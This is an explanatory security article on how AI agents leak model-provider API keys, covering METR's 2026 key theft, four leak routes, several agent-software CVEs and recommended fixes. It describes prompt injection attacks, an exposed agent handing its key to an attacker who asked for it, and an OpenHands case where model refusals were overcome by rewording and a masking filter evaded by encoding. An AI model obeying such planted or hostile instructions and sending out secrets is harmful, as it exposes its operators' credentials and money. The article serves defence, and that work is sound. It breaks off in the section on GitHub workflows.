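# How AI agents expose model-provider API keys, and how to prevent it

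## What a model-provider key is and how an agent comes to hold it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and runs tools, such as a shell or a web request, over several steps. Most agents send text over the internet to a model provider, a company or cloud service that runs a language model and sells access to it through an API (an interface for requests from other programs). The agent includes a provider key with each request, a secret string that authenticates the request and identifies the account to bill.

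Anyone who obtains the key can run models at the owner's expense, a practice known as LLMjacking, and can sometimes reach the owner's stored data as well. An agent is an awkward place to keep a key because it takes instructions in ordinary language, from both people and documents, and often has a tool that can read files on the machine where the key is stored. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had a key stolen in March 2026.

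Suppose a company runs an assistant for 200 employees. The assistant is an agent on a company server, with a shell tool that runs commands on that server. It can also search the company's document store and read and send messages through the mail system. The document store, the mail system and the model provider are its linked services, meaning outside systems that it calls with a stored credential. The company pays for one provider key, which all 200 employees share through the assistant and the operators keep in an environment variable on the server. The assistant also has a single service identity in the document store and the mail system, that is, one account under which it acts for everybody.

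### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to find the latest supplier contract and mail a summary to a colleague.

1. The employee signs in to the company's chat page and types the request. The page passes the text to the agent program.
2. The agent program builds an HTTP request to the model provider. The body of the request holds the conversation and a list of tools, each with a description and the form of its inputs. The header, a separate block of fields in front of the body, holds the provider key.
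3. The provider checks the key, runs the model on the body and charges the account behind the key. The model's reply names a tool, here the document search, and gives the arguments for it.
4. The agent program reads the arguments and runs the search, using its own credential for the document store.
5. The program sends a new request to the provider. This one contains the original conversation, the model's reply and the search result, with the key in the header again.
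6. The model's next reply calls the mail tool, and the program sends the message and reports back in the same way. When a reply contains no further tool call, the program shows the text to the employee.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this loop for tools that run on the customer's side. The model only produces a structured request, which the program may carry out. A task with two successive tool calls takes three billed API requests, each of which includes the key.

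The model receives the body of an API request but not the header, so a prompt alone cannot make it reveal a key that is only in the header. Tools can expose the key because whatever they print goes into the body of the next request. If a shell command prints the server's environment variables, including the key, the key becomes part of the conversation, and the model can then repeat it in an answer or pass it to another tool.

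What a tool can access therefore depends on where it runs. Anthropic runs web search, web fetch and a code-execution tool on its own servers, and code that runs there can't access the disk or environment of the customer's machine. For the shell tool, Anthropic publishes only the input format, and the customer's program runs the commands.

Providers use different header names for the key, which matters when writing a filter to strip keys from logs. OpenAI's *API Overview* and Anthropic's *Authentication* both specify the standard Authorization header with the word "Bearer" before the key, though Anthropic still accepts its older x-api-key header. Google uses x-goog-api-key for its Gemini models.

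### What the key opens, and for whom

A provider key is a bearer credential, which means it works for whoever holds it, without further proof of identity. The standard definition comes from OAuth, a widely used web authorisation protocol. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. A program that signs its requests with a private key never sends that key, whereas a provider key is sent in full with each call. Unless the operator has restricted the provider key to certain network addresses, the provider has little information to distinguish the company's assistant from a stranger with a copy.

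A stolen key lets the thief at least make model calls billed to the key's owner. Any further access depends on the provider and on how the key was set up. At OpenAI, keys belong to projects, which are divisions of a customer's organisation. According to OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform*, a service account's key can by default read and write all API resources in its project. Those resources include uploaded files, conversation threads and fine-tuned models, which the customer has trained further on its own data. For keys that belong to a person, OpenAI's *Assign API Key Permissions* lists three settings: All (the default), Restricted and Read Only. Read Only grants read permission on every endpoint, so it does little to protect the contents of uploaded files, such as contracts.

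A key can gain access to new services after it is created, as some Google keys did. For years Google told developers that keys for services such as Maps were safe to publish in a web page. In February 2026 Leon, of the security company Truffle Security, reported in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that an unrestricted key of this sort silently gained access to Gemini once somebody enabled Gemini in the same project. Leon found 2,863 such live keys in a November 2025 crawl of the public web. A stranger with one of them could reach uploaded files and cached content and run up charges. The team's demonstration only listed the available models, using a key from one of Google's own public websites. Gemini now rejects unrestricted keys of the old standard type, and new keys from Google's AI Studio work only for Gemini by default. Google scheduled all standard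 keys to stop working for Gemini in September 2026.

Administrative keys are a separate and more powerful type. OpenAI requires one for managing users, projects, other keys and audit logs. Anthropic's *Create an Admin API key* describes keys limited by scopes, some of which cover audit and compliance data. Calls outside a key's scopes fail. An assistant that answers employees' questions has no reason to hold an administrative key, but it can be given similar powers by accident. Anthropic divides a customer's organisation into workspaces, and its administrative API also accepts an ordinary personal or service account key if the creator did not tie it to one workspace. A personal key acts with its owner's roles, so if an administrator creates an untied one for the assistant, a leak could expose administrative functions as well as run up charges.

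### Where the key sits, and whether the agent's code can read it

Commands started by the shell tool normally run under the same operating-system account as the agent program, so they can read whatever that account can read. That includes keys kept in most of the usual storage places.

The most common place to keep the key is an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. Google recommends this, and both Google's and Anthropic's client libraries look for the key there automatically. By default, code that the agent runs can read the variable, because a program passes its environment on to the programs it launches. Some agents filter what they pass on. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a filter that removes variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names before it runs a command the model proposes, but this misses keys stored under other names. OpenAI's *Advanced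 Configuration* also describes a stricter setting that starts each command with an empty environment. Neither is enough without a sandbox, which limits what code can access, because on Linux a command can usually read the environment of another process under the same account.

Configuration files are no safer, because if the agent program can open a file, so can its shell. They can also be copied to other machines. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads variables from several settings files, and Anthropic's *Environment variables* notes that one of them applies to everyone on a project and is checked into source control. A key in that file ends up in every copy of the repository. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, by the security company Trail of Bits, examined software built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. It found long-lived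 keys in plain text, often in files that every account on the machine could read. Those permissions applied to Claude Desktop's configuration file on macOS and to the file where a community-made connector for the design service Figma saved its users' tokens. These keys were for linked services rather than the model provider, but a provider key in the same file would have been just as exposed.

The worst place for a key is a prompt or a tool definition, because the model then has the key as text and the key can leak without any code running. Developers put keys there by writing them into the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) or a tool's description, and users do it by pasting them into the chat. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the key may then be copied into the conversation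 history, execution logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. Some of those copies are saved to disk. Trail of Bits found that the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf stored conversation logs in files that any local account could read. If the key is instead inside the code that implements a tool, the model does not get it, because the provider receives only the tool's description and results. A shell command can still open the source file, though.

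A secrets manager is a service that stores secrets centrally and releases them to approved programs. Anthropic and Google both recommend using one in production. This keeps the key out of source code, but the agent program still has to fetch the key to fill in the header. Many deployments then copy the key into an environment variable, which brings back the original problem. Code that the agent runs may also be able to get the key directly from the secrets manager, if it can use the server's cloud identity.

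Kenney and colleagues checked for most of these openings in a product that keeps keys in a vault outside the agent's sandbox. From inside the sandbox, they searched 20 environment variables and 12 well-known credential paths, and tried the two network addresses from which Amazon's and Google's clouds issue machine identities. They found no key, and requests to both addresses timed out. The researchers work for the vendor, Corvic AI, and the evaluation had only 16 probes, so it provides little evidence about other products. Their list of locations is still useful for checking one's own server.

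An AI gateway is a server that stores provider keys and routes requests from many applications to many model providers, so the agent's machine does not need to hold the provider key. The agent sends its requests to the gateway's address, which Claude Code reads from a dedicated variable, and the gateway adds the key. Code on the agent's server then cannot read the provider key, as long as the gateway runs somewhere the agent's shell cannot reach. That code can usually read the credential the agent uses to log in to the gateway, however, and that credential can also be used to make model calls. The gateway also concentrates many keys in one place. A credential broker, a trusted component outside the agent that adds the key to approved requests, likewise keeps the key separate from the agent.

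Some deployments have no permanent key to store. With workload identity federation, the program presents a short-lived token from its cloud platform or another identity service, and the provider returns a short-lived access token. Anyone who obtains the access token can still use it until it expires. Anthropic warns that a long-lived secret earlier in the chain, such as a static cloud credential that can issue identity tokens, can undermine the arrangement.

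### The person, the program and the account that pays

When an employee uses the assistant, three identities are involved: the employee, the agent program, and the account that the provider bills. People who configure agents often treat them as one. The provider key connects the program to the billed account and carries no information about the employee.

In Anthropic's terms, a personal key "acts as" the user who owns it, and a service account key acts as a service account, an identity that the customer creates for a piece of software. A workspace key, an older type, does not act as any user or service account, and it keeps working after its creator leaves the organisation. Google's standard keys also do not identify a caller, though they do point to a project for billing.

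If an engineer at the company put a personal key on the assistant's server, Anthropic would attribute the requests of all 200 employees to that engineer, and the assistant would stop working the day the engineer left. A service account avoids both problems. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* presents it as a way to give each workload its own audit trail in place of a shared key. But that audit trail identifies the assistant, not the employee who made the request. Federation alone doesn't change this. In OpenAI's *Workload identity federation*, an API workload's token represents a service account in a project, regardless of which employee made the request.

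OpenAI's Dutch help index, *Beveiliging en API-sleutelveiligheid*, lists a "safety identifier", which a program can add to its requests so that OpenAI can link signs of abuse to a particular user without learning who that user is. Since the program supplies the value, a thief with the key could leave it out or make one up. The employee's identity is certain only at the company's own sign-in page, and the agent program has to record it and pass it on. Otherwise the document store and the mail system, like the provider, log only the assistant's account.

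### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Any of the 200 employees can have commands run on the server without a login there, by getting the model to call the shell tool. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. According to IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection*, the US standards institute NIST distinguishes two types. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text to the model. An employee might do this to get the assistant to do something its operators meant to forbid. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in material that the agent will read, such as a web page, a shared document or an incoming email. The planted text is often invisible to a human reader, according to SC Media's account of guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice. The agent program puts the user's request and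 the retrieved material into the same conversation, and the model can mistake one for the other. Kenney and colleagues cite a benchmark of ten defences in which none proved robust. Because the assistant reads email, anyone outside the company who can get a message into a mailbox it reads is a possible attacker.

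## The theft of METR's key in March 2026

According to METR (2026), published on 31 August, the attacker who stole METR's key found a web dashboard that controlled a researcher's agents. The attacker asked an agent for its provider key and did not need to hide instructions in an email or a document. The attacker then used the key for three weeks, and METR values that use at about $600,000.

Almost all the public information about the theft comes from this account. Press reports such as The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026) rely on it. Calif, METR's security consultant, validated the findings and made its own assessment. METR does not disclose the attacker's prompt, the agent's tools, how the agent read the key, or the model provider's name.

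### A METR key on a personal machine

The researcher ran the agents on a personal EC2 instance, a virtual server rented from Amazon. The researcher had deliberately made the dashboard on it reachable from the public internet, behind a Google sign-in. The instance also held a provider key for the account that METR uses for publicly available models.

METR had safer arrangements on its own systems. On 17 February, a few weeks before the theft, METR (2026) described a VPN (a private network that staff must sign in to), a rule that limited most services to approved devices, and an internal proxy that checked a token on every model request. The proxy is an AI gateway that programs call with a narrower credential instead of a provider key, according to METR's documentation, *LLM Proxy (Middleman)*. The documentation mentions a September 2026 change, so some of the features it describes are newer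 than the theft.

These controls did not cover a researcher's personal server. In METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), an outside auditor approved the design of the controls on METR's production platform, but the audit excluded even METR's own developer sandboxes. The attacker would not have found a METR key on this server if METR had kept its provider keys off personal machines. METR does not explain how the key got there, but it says it designed its security rules to spare researchers friction when they worked with public models.

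The damage was limited because METR uses separate keys for unreleased models, for models without their production safeguards and for access to models' hidden reasoning. This researcher had none of those keys, and the stolen key worked only for models already on public sale.

### The sign-in check that failed open

The dashboard was "vibe-coded", meaning an AI model wrote most of its code from plain-language instructions. METR reports that a fail-open flaw in it silently disabled authentication and left the system open to the internet for several days. A security check fails open if it lets requests through when it breaks, instead of refusing them.

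METR does not describe the bug, but other software has had similar ones. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a flaw in LiteLLM, an AI gateway. The part of LiteLLM that connects agents to tools did not reject requests when the caller's token failed validation. Wiz also saw attackers exploit an authentication bypass on that part of LiteLLM in its honeypots, decoy systems that record what attackers do.

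A fault like this is easy to miss because the owner can still get in. A check that failed closed would have locked the researcher out too, giving them a reason to fix it. Opening the dashboard in a browser with no Google session would probably have exposed the problem. METR set up a formal security review for researchers' public applications only after the theft. An earlier review that included this test could have kept the attacker from reaching the agents.

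### How the attacker probably found the site

METR suspects that the attacker searched recently registered websites for vibe-coded ones with keywords about language models or agents, to collect exposed provider keys. It gives certificate transparency lists as an example of where the attacker could have looked. METR inferred this from its investigation and does not publish the evidence.

A website needs a certificate to offer encrypted connections. The certificate is a signed file, issued by a certificate authority, that ties the site's domain name to a cryptographic key. In 2011 one authority, DigiNotar, wrongly issued certificates for Google domains, which let attackers intercept the traffic of many people in Iran. Certificate transparency was a response to such incidents. Authorities now enter new certificates in public logs that accept additions but no deletions, and Chrome has required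 this for all new certificates since 2018. Domain owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) describes outside monitoring services that do this for their customers.

The logs also give strangers a running list of new websites, including ones that no other page links to. In *Uninvited Guests*, Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis measured how quickly bots use this list. Between November 2021 and January 2022 they obtained 4,657 certificates for new domain names. Each name contained random characters that nobody could guess, so a visitor could only have learned it from the logs. The first request arrived 5.9 minutes after registration on average, and in some cases after 12 seconds. Most visiting addresses sent requests only to names that contained a well-known trademark, which suggests that their operators filter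 the logs by keyword. An attacker could filter for "agent" or "llm" in the same way.

Filtering on this scale does not take much equipment. In a test of *ReDence* (2026), a system that detects scam websites, two workstations processed 21.7 million domains from a public certificate feed in four weeks. They found 552,809 accessible websites, or roughly 20,000 a day, and ran an AI investigation of each one, which is far more work than a keyword search.

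A less revealing name might have delayed discovery, but it would not have been a reliable defence, because Kondracki and colleagues also saw bots that visited all kinds of names. A VPN would have protected the dashboard even with the sign-in check broken. METR used one for its production platform, where only authorised users on the VPN could reach the web pages. If the dashboard had been behind the same VPN, the attacker could have read its name in a public log but not opened it.

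### The request for the key

Once on the dashboard, the attacker prompted an agent to reveal its provider key, and the agent did so. The model could not have read the key from the request header, so the agent most likely used a shell or file tool to read it from an environment variable or a configuration file. The key could also have been in the agent's instructions.

The agent could not have revealed the key if its tools had been unable to read it and nobody had put it in the prompt. Without knowing where the key was, it is impossible to tell whether a small fix, such as removing the key from the environment of the agent's commands, would have been enough.

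The attacker also added an SSH public key to an account's list of authorised keys on the server, which gave them a way back in that did not depend on the dashboard. SSH is the usual way to log in to a remote server's command line, and anyone with a private key that matches one on the list can log in without a password. Repairing the sign-in page would not have removed this access. Replacing the provider key would not have been enough either, because the attacker could have logged in and looked for the new one.

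If a firewall had accepted SSH connections only from the researcher's IP address, the attacker could not have used the added key from anywhere else. METR does not say whether the instance had such a rule or how often the attacker logged in.

### Whether a refusal would have saved the key

The model could have refused to reveal the key, but that probably would not have stopped this attacker, who also obtained SSH access. A refusal might have stopped an attacker who tried each site on a long list only once.

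METR does not say how the attacker added the SSH key. If the attacker told an agent to add it, the model would also have had to refuse that request, which is harder to recognise as an attack because server owners often add SSH keys for good reasons. The model also had little way to tell the attacker from the researcher, since both used the same dashboard and the sign-in check no longer distinguished them. If the attacker added the key without the agent, for example through another function of the dashboard, the model had no chance to refuse.

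Someone with SSH access to the account that runs the agents can read the same files and environment variables the agents can, without using a model. A refusal by the model would have delayed the attacker, but the key would still have been on the machine.

Even if an exposed agent refuses to print its key, an attacker can use the provider account by giving the agent work. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, reported that strangers were sending the same simple question to honeypots to find open language models, "not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them."

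Keeping the provider key on a separate gateway would have protected it even from someone with SSH access to the instance. The attacker could still have used the instance's gateway credential, but METR could have revoked that credential without changing the provider key.

### Three weeks of unnoticed use

The dashboard was open for several days, but the theft lasted much longer because the attacker no longer needed the dashboard after copying the key.

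METR's figure of about $600,000 over 21 days averages roughly $29,000 a day, or $1,200 an hour. METR does not publish the daily use, which may have started small and grown. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*, the sum is the commercial value of credits that METR had received for free, so METR did not lose that amount in cash. An ordinary customer with a similar key could have received a bill for the full amount.

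METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed:

1. Its evaluations use very large numbers of tokens, the units of text by which providers measure use. Staff were also used to rate-limit errors, which a provider returns when an account sends too many requests. Many of these errors were spurious, so they did not suggest a thief.
2. Its internal usage dashboard did not show data on rate-limited requests to all users, even when such requests were occurring.
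3. METR was not paying for the tokens, so there was no natural ceiling on spending, and at the time there was no way to set a spending limit on keys of this type.

The first reason applies to any organisation with heavy and irregular use, because a high total is hard to interpret unless somebody knows which calls the organisation made itself. METR's proxy documentation describes a log that records each requester's email address or account number. Calls that a thief makes directly to the provider with a stolen key would appear in the provider's total but not in that log. If all of METR's own calls had gone through the proxy, regularly comparing the provider's total with the log's would have revealed the theft. However, the researcher's instance had its own key, and its legitimate calls may have bypassed the proxy too.

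The third reason is that METR was using free credits, so it had no monthly bill as a last resort for noticing the theft. At this rate of spending, though, a bill that arrived after the three weeks would have come too late to save any of the money. A spending limit would have stopped the calls automatically, but METR could not set one on this key. Its best option was an alert on unusual use, and it added spend alerts only afterwards.

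### METR's response

METR eventually realised that the large rise in use was not part of an evaluation and traced it to the personal instance. It revoked all of the researcher's access, stopped the instance and copied its disk to examine it. Stopping the instance also prevented the attacker from using the SSH key to get back in. METR then replaced every credential on the machine, copied and wiped the researcher's laptop, and alerted the provider. METR and Calif found no sign that the attacker had compromised anything beyond the one provider key.

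METR then expanded its rules on putting its credentials or data on outside machines. The rules address the most basic cause of the theft, but a researcher in a hurry may not follow them. METR's new review of public applications gives it a second chance to find a misplaced key, as long as the researcher reports the application.

METR also increased its monitoring, worked to remove alerts that were only noise, and added spend alerts to keys where possible. An alert does not stop the calls, so if one had been sent on Friday evening and read 60 hours later, on Monday morning, the attacker could still have run up about $70,000 in charges at $1,200 an hour. By 30 July METR had hired a security lead, begun to monitor for unusual use of API keys, and shortened the lifetime of its credentials. At the average rate of spending, a provider key that expired after a week would have reduced the amount stolen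 by about two thirds, unless the attacker had used SSH to fetch its replacement.

In early May 2026, after a tip-off, METR found that attackers were trying to phish its staff and making heavy use of agents to search its public systems for vulnerabilities. The attackers appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database query function with a bug that could have revealed unpublished evaluation data. It found no sign that the attackers discovered the bug or reached any non-public data.

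## Finding the routes by which a caller can obtain the key

METR's attacker obtained a key by asking an agent for it. A caller is anyone who can send an agent a request, set its parameters or supply text that it reads. Callers can also obtain a key without asking, sometimes without the key entering the model's context. There are four routes in all, and closing one can leave the others open, so an operator has to trace each of them.

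### Tracing the routes

Tracing starts at the key and works outwards. For the assistant with 200 employees, the operators would make five lists:

1. Every copy of the provider key, and every tool, script and process that can read it. Go by the permissions of the operating-system account, not by what the tool is for.
2. Everything the agent program passes back to the model after a tool call, including error messages and debug output.
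3. Every setting that determines where the program sends its model calls, and who can change it. Request parameters, shared prompts and project files all count.
4. Everyone whose text reaches the model. For the assistant, that means the employees, anyone who can email them and anyone who can add a file to the document store.
5. Every place the agent's output can go, such as the chat page, outgoing mail, web requests and log files, and who can read it there.

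A route is open if somebody who should not have the key can cause it to arrive where they can read it.

| Route | Precondition | Sign in the logs | Change that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent reads the key and repeats it | The key is in the prompt, or in a variable, file or process that a tool can read | A tool call that opens the environment, a credential file or another process; a key in a reply | Take the key out of prompts and out of reach of every tool |
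| 2. Debug output or an error contains the key | Code that handles the key prints it, and the agent program passes the output to the model | A key in the result of a command that had another purpose | Remove the print statement and filter tool output before the model receives it |
| 3. The caller changes the address of the model call | A caller can set the address, and the program still attaches the operator's key | A connection from the agent's server to an unfamiliar host | Attach the key only to requests for approved addresses |
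| 4. Planted instructions make the agent send the key out | The agent reads outsiders' text, can reach a secret and can send data out | An unrelated tool call soon after the agent reads outside material; a long encoded string in a web address or comment | Remove at least one of the three preconditions |

### Route 1: the agent reads the key and repeats it

The METR theft was a real attack, and it probably used this route.

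Blocking the tool that reads environment variables does not protect a key if another feature can read them too. GitLab's *CVE-2026-67427* (2026), an entry in its database of software vulnerabilities, describes this flaw in flyto-core, an open-source engine for automation and agent workflows. By default, flyto-core blocked two modules that read environment variables because they could leak API keys. But any workflow parameter could also name an environment variable, and the engine filled in the value without checking the blocklist. A workflow could then send the value out through any permitted module.

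A short list of permitted commands can fail in a similar way. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that run in automated jobs on GitHub, including one built on Google's Gemini CLI. Google's agent could use only a few shell commands, for tasks such as reading and searching files, and those commands ran in an environment without the credentials. But the agent program still had the key in its own process, where the permitted commands could read it. The researchers demonstrated this and reported it to Google.

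The first of the five lists, the list of readers, is meant to catch both mistakes. It has to include every feature that can open the place where the key is stored, including any that nobody thought to put on a blocklist. The dependable fix is to keep the key somewhere no tool can read, such as on a gateway or in a credential broker.

When searching the logs for this route, operators should check tool results as well as replies, and look for encoded forms of the key as well as plain text, because an agent can encode a key before repeating it. To test whether an attack had worked, Fendley and colleagues used software that searched the output for the secret, then decoded common encodings such as Base64 and searched again. Operators can run the same check on their own logs. If they find the key, they need to replace it and protect every log that contains it.

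### Route 2: debug output or an error contains the key

Developers often print a program's variables while working on it. In ordinary software the output goes to a terminal or a log that few people see, but in an agent it becomes part of the conversation. A forgotten print statement can therefore put a key in the conversation, and the caller can then ask for it. Error messages can do the same if they include the headers of a failed request.

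The best evidence on how common this is comes from a study of agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that give an agent a new ability. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a public marketplace, as of 12 February 2026, and examined them in three stages.

In the first stage, the researchers analysed the skills without running them (static analysis). A keyword search found 8,679 skills that mentioned credentials in their descriptions or code. In the descriptions, they looked for a credential term close to a verb such as "send" or "log", and for phrases typical of prompt injection or of attempts to trick a person into giving up a secret. For Python and JavaScript code, they used a parser to check whether a credential was passed to a function that prints, writes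 a file or sends data over the network. These checks left 3,156 candidates.

In the second, dynamic stage, the researchers ran each candidate in its own container with Claude Code and fake credentials. They put the credentials in the usual places, including environment variables and configuration files, and gave each one a unique marker so they could trace it. They ran each skill three times on an ordinary task and three times on hostile material, which contained an instruction to reveal the credentials. They recorded network traffic, unexpected file writes and printed output. They kept the 1,427 skills that showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or at least one hostile run.

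Many of those skills needed to transmit a credential to log in to an outside service. In the last stage, three researchers therefore compared each skill's behavior with its documented purpose. They cleared 907 skills and confirmed problems in 520, about 3% of the sample. They attributed 437 of the 520 cases to carelessness and 83 to malice.

The 520 skills had 1,708 separate issues, 1,371 of them in the careless skills. Chen and colleagues attributed 1,007 of the issues in careless skills to debug logging, which is 73.5% of the issues in those skills and 59% of all issues. The debug logging category also includes some credentials exposed in API responses. In one example, a Google Workspace skill printed the user's access token together with the refresh token, which can be used to obtain new access tokens.

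These figures cover credentials of every kind, from database passwords to cryptocurrency wallets, so they do not show how many skills would leak a provider key. They could also be too low, because the code analysis did not follow secrets copied into another variable and each run lasted at most two minutes. But Chen and colleagues' claim that 466 of the skills leaked during normal execution looks too high. By their own counts, 237 of the 520 leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs and qualified because of a hostile run, so at most 283 leaked consistently in ordinary use.

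The malicious skills were real attacks that somebody had published for others to install, although the study does not include a count of victims. One advertised weather forecasts while its script read the user's credential file and sent the contents to an outside server. SkillsMP removed all 83.

To close this route, developers need to remove the statements that print secrets. Chen and colleagues also recommend scanning a skill for secrets before publishing it, and having agent frameworks strip recognisable credentials from tool output before it enters the conversation. This filtering is a useful second layer, but it only catches formats it is set up to recognise. Operators checking their own tools should make each one fail at least once, for example by giving it an invalid address, because the error path may print more than the normal one.

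The owner of an exposed key has to replace it even after the code is fixed, because copies of the code may still contain the key. In 107 skills, the developers had written credentials directly into the source. After they removed the credentials, more than 50 independent copies of the repositories still contained them.

### Route 3: the caller changes where the agent sends its request

Most software that calls a model has a setting for the provider's address, often called the base URL. It can be changed for legitimate reasons, such as to use a gateway or a model on the company's own hardware. But if a caller can change it to the address of their own server and the program still attaches the operator's key, that server receives the key in the request header.

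The key can leak without the model seeing it or following a malicious instruction, so neither a refusal by the model nor a filter on its replies can prevent such a leak.

#### The flaw in flyto-core

A flaw in flyto-core called CVE-2026-67425 is a clear example. (A CVE number identifies a publicly listed software vulnerability.) OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3573* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, includes the faulty code, which worked as follows:

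1. A caller used the module for chatting with a model and gave the address of a server under the caller's control.
2. The module passed the address to a filter, which accepted it.
3. The caller had not supplied a key, so the module took the operator's key from an environment variable.
4. The module put the key in the Authorization header and sent the request to the caller's server.

The filter was meant to prevent server-side request forgery, an attack in which an outsider gets a server to contact internal systems that the outsider cannot reach directly. It rejected private addresses and accepted public ones without checking whether they belonged to the model provider. Rejecting private addresses protects an internal database, but an attacker who wants a key can use a server on the public internet.

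Three other modules had the same fault. One did not filter the address at all, and another leaked the key for a Qdrant database instead of a model provider. The flaw has a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. *CVE-2026-67425* (Kandhare, 2026) states that an attacker only needed to be able to call the chat module, through either flyto-core's web API or its MCP connection.

The published evidence is a demonstration in which the reporter captured a fake key on a local server and confirmed that a running copy of flyto-core would send a request, with the key attached, to an unrelated public website.

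The patch ties the operator's key to the provider's official address. A caller who wants to use another address must supply a key for it, unless the operator has put that address on a trusted list. Companies that use a gateway need to add its address to that list.

The advisories give different version numbers for the fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-67425* (2026), a copy of the official CVE record, gives 2.26.6, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-67425* (2026) and OSV's other entry give 2.26.7. OSV's list of versions on PyPI, where most people get Python packages, stops at 2.26.5, so 2.26.6 may never have appeared there. Operators should install 2.26.7 or later, which is safe according to both accounts. GitLab's *CVE-2026-67426* also gives 2.26.7 as the first safe version for a different flyto-core flaw, which has a severity score of 9.3.

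An address check also has to cover redirects, in which a server responds to a request with another address to try. GitLab's *CVE-2026-67424* (2026) describes flyto-core modules that checked only the first address and then followed redirects into the internal network. That flaw gave access to internal systems, but a check on the provider's address would have a similar gap if the program sent the key along when it followed a redirect.

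#### Project files and shared prompts

The caller does not have to send the address in a request. In Claude Code, a settings file inside a project could set it. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) showed how an attacker could use this against a developer who downloaded the project. The researchers, from the security company Check Point, routed Claude Code's traffic through their own proxy and saw that the program contacted the configured address before the developer had said whether to trust the project. Every request included the full provider key.

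This flaw is CVE-2026-21852. Check Point reported it in October 2025, and Anthropic fixed it in December by delaying all API requests until the user accepts the trust prompt. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026), the official record, gives 2.0.65 as the fixed version and listed no known exploitation as of 21 January 2026, so the case was a researchers' demonstration. The fix still depends on the user's judgement, because someone who trusts a malicious project may also accept its settings. Developers should read a project's settings files before opening it in an agent, and reviewers should treat changes to those files as they would changes to the code.

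Donenfeld and Vanunu also found that a thief with one developer's key could obtain files that colleagues had uploaded to the same workspace. Anthropic's API does not let customers download files they have uploaded to a workspace, so the researchers asked Claude to copy a file with its code-execution tool and then downloaded the copy.

A shared prompt can redirect requests in the same way. LangSmith, LangChain's platform for testing and monitoring software that uses language models, includes a public library of prompts and agents. BeyondMachines explains that one LangSmith feature let a prompt run on any service compatible with OpenAI's API. In another demonstration, the security company Noma Security showed that somebody could publish an agent with a malicious proxy already configured, and anyone who tried the agent would send their API key and prompts through that proxy. The Hacker News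 (2025) reported that the flaw, which Noma named AgentSmith, had a severity score of 8.8 and that LangChain had patched it.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2582* has since described a related risk in LangSmith's software library. A program that loads a public prompt may also load the prompt's settings for the model connection, which can include an attacker's address or proxy. Prompts from the user's own organisation load without an additional warning, so an attacker with one stolen LangSmith key could plant a malicious prompt for the key owner's colleagues to use.

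#### Signs of a redirected request

The clearest sign is a connection from the agent's server to a host that is neither the provider nor the company's gateway. A firewall that logs outgoing connections will record it, but the agent's own log may not if it contains only the model's name and the text. Comparing the agent's log with the provider's can also reveal the problem, because a call that went to an attacker's server may be missing from the provider's log. This comparison will not detect a proxy that forwards each call to the real provider, but those calls should arrive from an unfamiliar network address.

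An expert quoted by Security Magazine advised anyone who had used a malicious proxy in LangSmith to replace their keys and check their logs. The same advice applies to every case of this kind, because the attacker still has the key after the address is corrected.

### Route 4: planted instructions make the agent send the key out

An attacker can steal a key by indirect prompt injection only if the agent reads the planted text, can reach a secret and can send data out. *GitInject* (2026), a study of agents in software build systems, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", a term from the developer Simon Willison. The assistant for 200 employees meets all three conditions because it reads incoming mail, can read its own environment with the shell tool and can send messages.

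#### An image that carries a secret

*OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta*, an August 2025 post on the security blog Embrace The Red, shows the whole sequence in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The blogger planted instructions in a web page. The agent read the page and followed the instructions, which led it to find a GitHub access token in its environment and add the token to the address of an image. When the chat window tried to load the image, it sent the token to the blogger's server without the user clicking anything.

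The attack got past two safeguards. The model refused the first attempts, but the author overcame the refusals by rewording the prompt. OpenHands also had a filter that detected the token and masked it in the output, so the author had the agent encode the token, which the filter then failed to detect.

The author demonstrated this on their own token, not a provider key, but the same channel could carry any secret the agent can read. The author reported the flaw in March 2025 and published it almost five months later, when there was still no fix.

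The recommended change is to stop the chat page from loading images from unapproved sites, using a standard browser setting called a content security policy. This blocks only one route for leaking data, and a careless list of approved sites can leave that route open. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages was allowed to contact any address on Hugging Face, where anybody can publish AI models and files. An attacker could direct the agent to files the attacker controlled and use the requests to send out data such as environment variables, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316*. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) lists 2.1.163 as the first fixed version. On a site that hosts outsiders' files, the approval should cover particular paths instead of the whole domain.

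#### Issues and pull requests on GitHub

GitHub, where many software projects keep their code, can start an automated job, called a workflow, whenever somebody reports a problem (an issue) or proposes a change (a pull request). On a public project, anyone can do either. The workflow may hold secrets, such as a provider key.

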